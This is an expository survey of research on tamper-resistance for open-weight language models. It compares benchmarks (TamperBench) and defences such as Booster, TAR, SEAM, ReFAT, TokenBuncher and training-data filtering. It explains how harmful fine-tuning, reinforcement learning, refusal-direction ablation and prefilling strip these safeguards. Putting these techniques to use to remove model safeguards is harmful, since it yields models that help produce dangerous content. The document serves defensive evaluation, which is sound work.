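A fixed attack can make a defence look good because its settings don't suit the defended model. TamperBench therefore searches automatically, over 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, for the settings that produce the highest StrongREJECT score. It reports the most harmful result among the trials that stayed within the utility limit, a loss of at most a tenth of the original MMLU-Pro score. The embedding attack is an exception because it takes seven or eight times as much compute. TamperBench uses one published configuration for it, so its results may understate the danger.

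The utility rule relies on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, the limit is a loss of 4.5 percentage points, while the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so some trials near the limit were probably misclassified. MMLU-Pro still seems a reasonable choice of test, because when its score fell by at least a tenth, scores for conversation, following instructions, mathematics and one programming test each fell by at least that much in 79–89% of cases.

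### Every model failed at least one attack

The 21 models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers. At least one attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the utility limit.

One variant of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker could have done almost as well without jailbreak-tuning. The embedding attack was comparatively weak on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

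Refusal training made little difference after harmful tampering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has had substantial refusal training, and Llama-3-8B, the base model without it, each refused about 10% of harmful requests on average after the malicious attacks. The instruct model was a little more harmful because its answers were slightly more specific and convincing. In the Qwen3 family, however, the models with further training resisted tampering slightly better than their base versions, so neither kind is consistently easier to tamper with.

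The lower scores of some of the smallest models aren't evidence of a stronger safeguard. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, because it gave worse answers. Their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%.

Hossain and colleagues ran a shorter search on two larger models, which did no better. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88, about the same as Qwen3-8B. Results from two models and two kinds of attack are limited evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

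Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly lowered the worst score, from 0.88 to 0.76. It also refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, while the others, including circuit breakers and ReFAT, stayed close to the undefended model's 10%. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where the undefended model scored about 0.45 and guessing gives 0.10. Part of the loss came from the 22% of its replies that had no answer letter. When a language model graded the answers instead, TAR's score rose only to 0.24.

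The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which evaluator is used. StrongREJECT has a second evaluator, a small model trained to imitate the usual rubric's scores. With that evaluator, TAR's average score under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 without a defence, which looks like a much larger improvement than the 0.12 drop in the worst score.

### Seven rebuilt defences

A released checkpoint shows how a defence works on only one model, so Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks.

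| Defence | What the training does | Result under TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limits what one harmful step can gain | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CRL | Groups the activations of harmful prompts together | As for Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Trains refusal into selected neurons | As for Booster |
| SDD | Pairs harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated answers | As for Booster |
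| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, with MMLU-Pro down to 0.07–0.09 |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs the activations of selected layers | As for CTRL |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | Down from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |

A defence can fail a test because the testers rebuilt it incorrectly, so the researchers checked their versions against easier attacks. Booster lowered Llama-2-7B's score after one LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03, and CTRL lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 0.58 to 0.37, so both rebuilt versions have some effect. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in these checks, even with its developers' own code. It was designed to prevent damage from harmless fine-tuning, so we learn little from its failure against deliberate attacks.

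The collapse in MMLU-Pro scores needs a similar check. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data, without CTRL's rewriting, lowered scores just as much, so the rewriting is probably not the cause. The T-Vaccine models often copied an example answer from the prompt, stopped before answering, or gave a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had measured usefulness only after the customer's fine-tuning, which may have repaired some of this damage. In a fine-tuning service, a model that performs poorly before the customer's training may be acceptable, but most people who download an open-weight chat model expect it to work straight away.

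### The same defences against a weaker attack

Full-strength attacks go well beyond what Booster's developers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried a much weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They used Booster and a version of TAR taken from T-Vaccine's code, and gave the defender a search of its own:

1. They searched for the strongest attack within the weak limits, using the undefended model.
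2. They searched for the defence settings that best withstood that attack.
3. They searched again for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the newly defended model.

The third step matters because the defender had tuned the settings against one attack. Without a new search, the result might have shown only that the defence could stop that attack.

Tuning the defences helped against the weak attack. A tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B, which also started at 0.56, fell only to 0.41. Tuned TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of model ability in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro by 0.08 instead of 0.14. But after the full-strength LoRA attack, every model scored 0.82 or higher with both default and tuned settings.

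Huang and colleagues wrote about a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of Booster protects well against a mild case of this. Booster can have a high worst-case score R for a small budget B and a low R for a large one. The 0.82 refutes the claim that Booster protects open weights, where the attacker sets the budget, but its developers didn't make that claim.

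Booster's record is mixed even in its own setting. Its score of 0.41 on Llama-3-8B is considerable harm from a weak attack, in which 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, less than half the smallest share in the original tests. A company using Booster would still need to limit how much data each customer can upload. TAR's results are harder to excuse, because its threat model includes full-strength fine-tuning.

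A developer of open-weight models might still want Booster as protection against accidents. Someone who trains a school chatbot on data with a few bad examples won't search for the settings that do the most damage. The weak attack approximates this case reasonably well, but it is pessimistic because it does include such a search.

### Longer training

TamperBench's two attacks differ in both length and share of harmful data, so comparing them can't show how much length alone matters. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) isolated length in *A Few Steps Further*. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then ran one kind of harmful-only LoRA fine-tuning at three learning rates and measured harmfulness at 21 points along each run.

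All 72 runs on defended models left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. An imperfect defence can let harmfulness rise and still be worth having, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against these defences. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. But the defence VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

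Zloczower and colleagues trace the pattern to the defences' training losses. Vaccine and T-Vaccine train against disturbances up to a fixed size, and Booster and TAR train against a simulated attack of fixed length. The developer sets these limits before release, and the losses don't cover fine-tuning that goes past them. A developer could raise the limits, but the attacker chooses a budget afterwards and can raise it too.

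The same paper cites a check from earlier research on attacks against neural networks, in which testers plot an attack's success against its number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps no longer helps. Booster's original results fail a version of this check, because doubling the customer's data from 1,000 to 2,000 examples, with the same number of passes, raised the harmful rate from 8.3% to 33.6%.

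### Reinforcement learning instead of example answers

All the harmful fine-tuning described so far has been supervised, meaning that the attacker supplies harmful requests together with the answers the model should learn. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the requests. The model writes several answers to each one, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. TamperBench doesn't include any reinforcement learning attacks.

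*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using roughly equal computing resources. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most harmful supervised run raised the share of unsafe replies to StrongREJECT's requests from 5.8% to 68.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 89.4% to 49.4%. Reinforcement learning reached 78.6% unsafe replies and left GSM8K accuracy at 89.2%. On Ministral-8B, the gentlest supervised run reached 69.0% unsafe replies with no loss on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning reached 83.7%.

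They then attacked defended models with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures for unsafe replies are again the percentage that a moderation model flagged, not StrongREJECT scores.

| Defence | Unsafe before attack | Unsafe after attack, lowest to highest | GSM8K before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 70.0–79.9 | 89.4 |
| RepNoise | 1.9 | 66.5–85.0 | 77.0 |
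| CTRAP | 0.0 | 55.6–76.7 | 60.2 |
| Booster | 0.0 | 46.0–70.9 | 69.0 |
| SEAM | 6.1 | 61.7–71.9 | 36.4 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0 | 0.0–1.3 | 87.6 |

CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make a model lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The four older defences all lost their protection within 50 training steps. Booster did best of the four but still let through about half or more of the requests.

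This may be because Booster's loss limits the gain from a step towards particular written answers, and reinforcement learning never uses those answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever compliant replies the model already produces occasionally, which can move the weights in a different direction. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about defences that simulate supervised training. But they used each older defence with its default settings, and TamperBench's results for Booster suggest that tuning might have improved both its resistance and its GSM8K score.

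The TokenBuncher defence targets the variety in a model's answers, which reinforcement learning needs. In a simplified version of one common algorithm, the model writes four answers to a request, and training favours each one according to how far its reward is above the average of the four. If all four are refusals with a reward of −1, none is above the average and the model learns nothing. If one complies instead and earns +1, the average is −0.5 and that answer is 1.5 above it, so training makes it more likely.

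The developer therefore trains the model to answer harmful requests with very low entropy, which means giving nearly the same refusal every time. Feng and colleagues prove a bound that supports this:

‖∇J‖ ≤ C · √H

J is the reward the attacker wants to maximise, H is the average entropy of the model's answers, and C is a constant. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient available to the attacker. The bound restricts the attacker only on requests where the entropy is low. A simple version of the method left the model giving varied answers to some unfamiliar requests, and the attacker's reinforcement learning built on those answers. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence too, rewarding low entropy, because this exposes the model to more of its own unusual answers.

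The method also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely words in replies to harmful requests. An attack that makes those words more likely also amplifies the noise, so the model tends to produce nonsense. Ordinary answers seldom use those words, so the noise does them little harm.

TokenBuncher kept the share of unsafe replies below 2% across three models and all four algorithms. Extending the attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 500 steps didn't change this, while Booster fails against longer attacks. TokenBuncher was weaker when the attacker's requests differed from those used to train the defence, and requests that used invented scenarios and role-play raised the share to about 14%. Adding some of that material to the defence training reduced it to 0.5% or less, but this helps only if the developer anticipates the right material before release.

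An attacker can also combine the two kinds of training. When Feng and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, harmfulness could return, though the model lost some of its basic abilities. Adding SEAM's loss term to TokenBuncher made this decline much larger. Feng and colleagues accept that an attacker can still obtain a harmful but less capable model, and they don't present TokenBuncher as a complete solution. Other researchers have begun to include more defences in reinforcement learning experiments, including T-Vaccine in *HarmRLVR* (2025). TokenBuncher's figures come from its developers, as did the first encouraging results for RepNoise and TAR.

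TamperBench's results apply to safeguards that work by refusal. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack hazardous knowledge in the first place.

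## SEAM and ReFAT, built against different kinds of tampering

Most defences against harmful fine-tuning try to keep a model refusing harmful requests while someone trains it to comply. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) proposed a different approach, called SEAM. A SEAM model works normally when released, but harmful fine-tuning is supposed to ruin its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. ReFAT, developed mainly at Meta, is designed to defend against a kind of tampering that involves no training. Each defence did well in its developers' main tests but poorly against the kind of tampering the other addresses.

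### How SEAM turns fine-tuning against the model

SEAM relies on two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the training loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary, harmless ones. The developer trains the model on:

loss = unlearning loss + α · refusal loss + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is lowest, at −1, when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's training step follows g_h downhill, and it changes the loss on harmless text by roughly:

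change in harmless loss ≈ −η · (g_h · g_b)

Suppose g_h is (3, 4), g_b is (4, 3) and the learning rate η is 0.01. The step lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and the harmless loss by 0.24. If SEAM has turned g_b to (−4, −3), the same step still lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 but raises the harmless loss by 0.24, so the attacker's progress damages the rest of the model.

The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less likely from the start, which lengthens the attack, since a short one might not damage the model enough. This loss resembles RepNoise's ascent term. The refusal loss is the ordinary loss on refusals to harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left out the refusal loss, the model's general ability was near chance before any attack. Without the cosine term, fine-tuning hardly affected the model's ability.

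To minimise the cosine, the developer has to know how each gradient changes as the weights change. Computing this exactly is impractical for billions of weights, so SEAM compares gradients at two nearby points:

change in g along direction v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, although a very small ε causes rounding problems. The cosine term makes training take about three times as long.

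### SEAM's results under fine-tuning

The main test was harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat at five learning rates. The harmfulness score in the table is a classifier's average rating, from 0 to 100. Ability is average accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU, where a score around 25 is close to guessing.

| | Before attack | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
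| Harmfulness, undefended | 5.0 | 47.3 | 77.5 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Harmfulness, SEAM | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Ability, undefended | 51.6 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Ability, SEAM | 50.8 | 47.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 26.6 |

At the lower rates the SEAM model kept refusing, and at the two highest it produced strings of disconnected words. The scores after each attack are averages over 20 random seeds and varied little between them, so unlike RepNoise's result, this one doesn't depend on one lucky run. The researchers also tried LoRA and a different optimiser, as well as runs of up to 50,000 steps at low learning rates. The model either stayed below 10 on harmfulness or collapsed.

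Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. They say that no attack in their main comparison achieved this, but three results elsewhere in the paper meet both conditions. Llama-2's harmfulness reached 11.7, with ability at 49.7, when the attacker used categories of harm missing from the defence training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 17.5 with ability at 40.4, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6 with ability at 35.5. These are small breaches, since undefended versions of the two Llama 3 models scored about 78 under the same attacks.

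Attacks that try to preserve the model's ability gave more worrying results. When the attacker's training also rewarded good performance on harmless text, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 as the weight on that reward increased, and ability rose slightly too. Wang and colleagues tested no higher weights and leave stronger attacks of this type to future work.

SEAM has also done worse in other researchers' tests. Feng and colleagues found that it failed against reinforcement learning, and that even before that attack it had cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on school-level maths problems by more than half. Wang and colleagues measured a drop of less than three points for a Qwen2.5 model of that size, perhaps because their benchmarks don't require the model to write out several steps of working.

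### A training-free edit against SEAM and TAR

Refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations, which anyone with the weights can suppress without training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM and TAR against a permanent weight edit that suppresses this direction in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They also tried prefilling the opening words of the model's answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of harmful requests.

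| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
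| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

The edit made SEAM nearly as harmful as the undefended model, and SEAM did not self-destruct. With a single edit applied to every question, SEAM's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, about as much as the undefended model's.

Prefilling alone did little here but worked better on some smaller models. It raised SEAM's rate from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the edit and prefilling together reached 80%, compared with 41% for the edit alone.

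These numbers may understate how well both defences work, because Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR models. They trained SEAM on different data from the original, and their TAR simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while the original biology safeguard used 64. However, the original SEAM model was also vulnerable. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that a similar edit succeeded on 98% of requests against their own model, compared with 99% against the undefended one.

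The second problem is how Kuo and colleagues counted successes. They tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful reply. This can inflate the success rate even if the edits have no effect. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies as harmful and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in 96 tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%.

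They therefore also tested smaller numbers of attempts. One variant chosen at random succeeded against SEAM on only 4% of BeaverTails requests, but one chosen in advance using separate requests succeeded on 58%. On HarmBench, one variant chosen in advance succeeded on just 8%, and it took five variants to reach 90%. So an attacker needs some trial and error, but far fewer than 96 attempts.

TAR's figures are harder to interpret because the paper reports two different sets of results for what it describes as the same full search. The main results are 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but the analysis of smaller searches lists 68% and 77%. The 33% looks like the mistake, since five random variants already reached 52% in that analysis. TAR also answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, more than the undefended model did.

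TAR's better score on BeaverTails may not mean much either. On a small Gemma model, the edit raised TAR's rate from 5% to 76%. Kuo and colleagues think TAR does better on Llama because it keeps the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart, and they support this with plots. But their TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% for the undefended model, and a less capable model may write fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

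*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found the same kind of weakness in three open models: a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, Qwen3.5-9B, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The study used malicious system prompts combined with prefilling, and separately suppressed refusal inside the model. Harmful replies increased substantially. The study counts prompts as tampering, a broader definition than Che, Casper and colleagues use, but its second attack is tampering by either definition. The SafeLM result suggests that moving safety training earlier doesn't by itself solve the problem.

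### ReFAT and the suppressed refusal direction

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) began with a study of how four types of jailbreak change the activations of three chat models (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024, *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*). The prompts looked very different, but they all tended to weaken activity along the refusal direction. When the researchers restored that activity to its usual level, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

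This gave them a cheap way to imitate jailbreaks during training. Searching for a new adversarial prompt at every training step can take thousands of passes through the model. ReFAT instead suppresses the refusal direction and trains the model to refuse anyway:

loss = p · L_suppressed(refusals) + (1 − p) · L(refusals) + L(helpful answers)

L is the ordinary training loss, and L_suppressed is the same loss with the refusal direction suppressed. The researchers set p to 0.5, so the model practises refusing under both conditions. The helpful answers to harmless requests keep the model useful. The method recalculates the refusal direction throughout training because it shifts as the weights change.

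Yu and colleagues then measured how often each model gave harmful answers with the direction suppressed. The table shows the percentage, averaged over three automatic judges.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any attack, so suppression added less than three points. MMLU scores stayed within one point of the originals. ReFAT also helped against jailbreaks, lowering the success rate of GCG, the automatic prompt search, from 27.1% to 13.3% on Llama. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the refusal direction from more varied text.

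The result is strong, but the test used nearly the same suppression as the training, so it doesn't show how ReFAT would perform against an edit chosen differently. Yu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

In TamperBench, the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fared no better than most models. Its worst StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, and after malicious attacks it refused only about 9–13% of harmful requests on average, much like the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues name two defences with partial improvements, and ReFAT isn't one of them. TamperBench's nine attacks don't include suppressing the refusal direction, which ReFAT was built to resist, so its ranking doesn't measure how well ReFAT resists that attack.

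### Why resistance to one does not carry over

A simplified example of refusal helps explain both failures. Suppose a harmful request produces two signals, a main one of strength 2.0 along the refusal direction and a backup of strength 0.2, and the model refuses if they add up to more than 1. Suppressing the main signal leaves only 0.2, so the model complies.

ReFAT strengthens the backup signal. If that signal rises to 1.5, the model still refuses even without the main signal. But fine-tuning can affect more than one direction. It changes the weights that produce both signals, and gradient descent weakens whatever prevents a compliant answer. If training cuts both signals to a tenth, the total falls from 3.5 to 0.35 and the model complies. ReFAT's loss doesn't make that training slower or harder, because the loss covers only the weights the developer releases.

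SEAM has the opposite gap. It makes following the harmful gradient damage the model, but an edit that suppresses refusal doesn't follow that gradient. The edit removes the main refusal signal directly and leaves the rest of the network mostly unchanged. SEAM's cosine term doesn't cover such a change. Its refusal loss doesn't help much either, because it teaches the model to refuse in the usual way, along a direction that the attacker can suppress.

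The same reasoning applies to TAR and Booster, which simulate fine-tuning, and to any other defence that trains against one kind of change. The protection sometimes extends to other attacks, as when ReFAT's training made jailbreaks less effective. In that case, Yu and colleagues had evidence that jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism as the attack ReFAT trained against. Without such evidence, a developer has to test each kind of tampering separately.

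### ART and combined defences

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after a common term for the edit. It resembles TAR, but the simulated attack is an edit. In each round, the developer suppresses refusal in a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely. ART can be added to a model that already has another safeguard.

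On the small Gemma model, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% on its own, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

A second experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared the edit with fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. The figures are attack success rates on BeaverTails, in per cent.

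| Defence | Fine-tuning | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR + ART | 43.0 | 67 |

ART alone had the best result against the edit but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR improved both results. But an attacker can choose whichever method works better on each model, so the relevant figure is the higher one in each row, which is still 67% for the best combination.

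Two figures differ sharply from earlier results. TAR's 83% under the edit is far above the 26% in the first experiment, possibly because Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and different test questions. SEAM gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues had used it to keep harmfulness below 10 with similar mixtures of harmful and harmless data. The model, the data and the scoring all differed, so SEAM may transfer poorly to other settings, or Kuo and colleagues' copy may have been weak.

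Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 500 more varied refusals that explain at length why a request is harmful, to spread refusal over more of the answer. The edit's success rate fell from 98% to 36%. A developer would also need to check that this extra training left SEAM's resistance to fine-tuning intact.

Both remedies make refusal harder to switch off but leave the knowledge behind harmful answers in the model. Kuo and colleagues expect simple attacks to keep working as long as that knowledge remains, and argue that a robust safeguard will have to eliminate it.

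## Filtering the training data, and how missing knowledge can return

Developers can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the documents that contain it from the training data.

### Why an attacker has to teach a filtered model

Suppose a hazardous subject consists of 1,000 facts, none of which helps anyone guess another. A developer suppresses all of them in one model and leaves them out of a second model's training data. An attacker fine-tunes both models on the same 100 facts. In the suppressed model, most of the other 900 may come back, as happened with suppressed facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment. In the filtered model, those 900 facts were never in the weights, so the attacker has to find them and train the model on each one.

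Editing activations, pruning or fine-tuning on harmless text can only expose knowledge the weights already contain. The gentler start that defeated TAR can't supply a missing fact either, though it could help a filtered model learn faster.

Knowledge of real subjects is harder to filter out completely. A model that understands general biology well can infer some of what the developer removed, and every filter misses some documents. Only experiments can show how much an attacker must supply to restore the missing knowledge. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment with English and Korean, but only on small models.

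### The filter in Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with much larger models. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final phase with more instructional and specialist material. The models differed in how much text on hazardous biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

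The filter has two stages. In the first, a program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on proxy topics for biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous. This stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

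The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist catches. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. The weak filter is the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removes only 5.0%. Neither filter noticeably reduced the model's abilities outside biology, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

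They also found that WMDP overstates what a model knows about biology. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. They made two stricter tests. One leaves out the questions that three other models could all guess from the answer options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and rates each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side.

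On the test without visible options, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breakers lowered the score further. Judged only by the released weights, filtering worked about as well as a safeguard added after training.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breakers did. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topics, in roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models showed what the researchers call substantial resistance throughout. Circuit breakers failed at least ten times sooner, with or without extra training against simulated attacks on the activations. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breakers, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous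 biology.

Harmless fine-tuning had restored hidden knowledge in models protected by RMU and several other methods, but it restored none in the filtered models. This is what one would expect if those models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

The 10,000-step figure still comes from the developers' own tests. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four fine-tuning runs, two with LoRA and two with full fine-tuning, all at the same learning rate. An attacker would try other rates and keep the best run. Filtering doesn't rely on making training unstable, so there is less reason to expect it to collapse suddenly, but a better-chosen rate could still teach the model the missing material faster. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist, and they released the models so that others can look for such attacks.

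The blocklist and the text for the attacks also came from the same collection of documents. The filter might therefore have missed hazardous topics that the collection leaves out, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Computing time is hardly an obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that creating the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000. But that sum includes writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and much of the text comes from published biology papers. Truly dangerous instructions should be harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

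Filtering offers less protection where the missing data are easy to obtain. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability, so the exclusion was not reliable.

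### When the prompt contains the answer

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract, which makes the answer obvious even to someone without expertise.

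The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They had never learned the facts, but they could still understand text that contained them, and filtering is meant to preserve that ability. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and add what they find to their own prompts. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is true of looking up one fact, but a model that can combine twenty papers and explain how they fit together would help much more, and the test didn't measure this.

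Circuit breakers have the opposite strengths. Their scrambling also affects hazardous text in the prompt, so models with circuit breakers often failed the open-book questions. The researchers therefore combined the two safeguards, and the table summarises their results.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the missing topics | Resists for about 10,000 steps | Fail at least ten times sooner | Much like filtering, perhaps slightly better |
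| Solved examples in the prompt | Weaker than circuit breakers | Stronger than filtering | Resists |
| Changes to activations | Stronger when the options are hidden | Stronger on multiple choice, with the additional training | More resistant |
| The answer in the prompt | Fails | Resist | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fail | Fails |

The last row shows the limit of combining the two safeguards. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breakers, and the prompt then supplies the facts that filtering left out. Neither step is difficult, and an attacker who knows about both safeguards can do both. The combination is still useful against people who only write prompts, and an attacker who fine-tunes the model must still have the right documents at hand whenever the model needs them.

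O'Brien and colleagues also tried training filtered models on false facts. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real material, but it didn't clearly improve on filtering alone. In many cases the false documents even raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better, and that rewriting each document separately didn't give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

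### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter has to label every document correctly, because removing harmless documents and keeping hazardous ones both cause problems. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a precision of 44% for O'Brien and colleagues' filter when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, which means that more than half of what it removes at that setting is harmless. The other 2% of hazardous documents stay in the training data, and in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents that could still be a lot of text.

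An alternative is to train on everything but store the hazardous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. Its largest experiment used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and steered what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into a small set of neurons. After the researchers deleted those neurons and retrained the model on two hazardous documents, its loss on such documents was still 0.182 higher than before, while its loss on general text was 0.032 higher. Retraining on two documents is a very mild attack, so this result is only early evidence of durability.

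Shilov and colleagues, working mainly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The developer divides the weights into two groups, θ_forget and θ_retain, before training begins. Each kind of text then gets different treatment:

- For text labelled as hazardous, the model computes its answer with all the weights, but the training step uses the gradient (∇_forget L, 0). Only the forget weights change.
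- For text labelled as harmless, the forget weights are zero while the model computes its answer, so it learns to manage without them.
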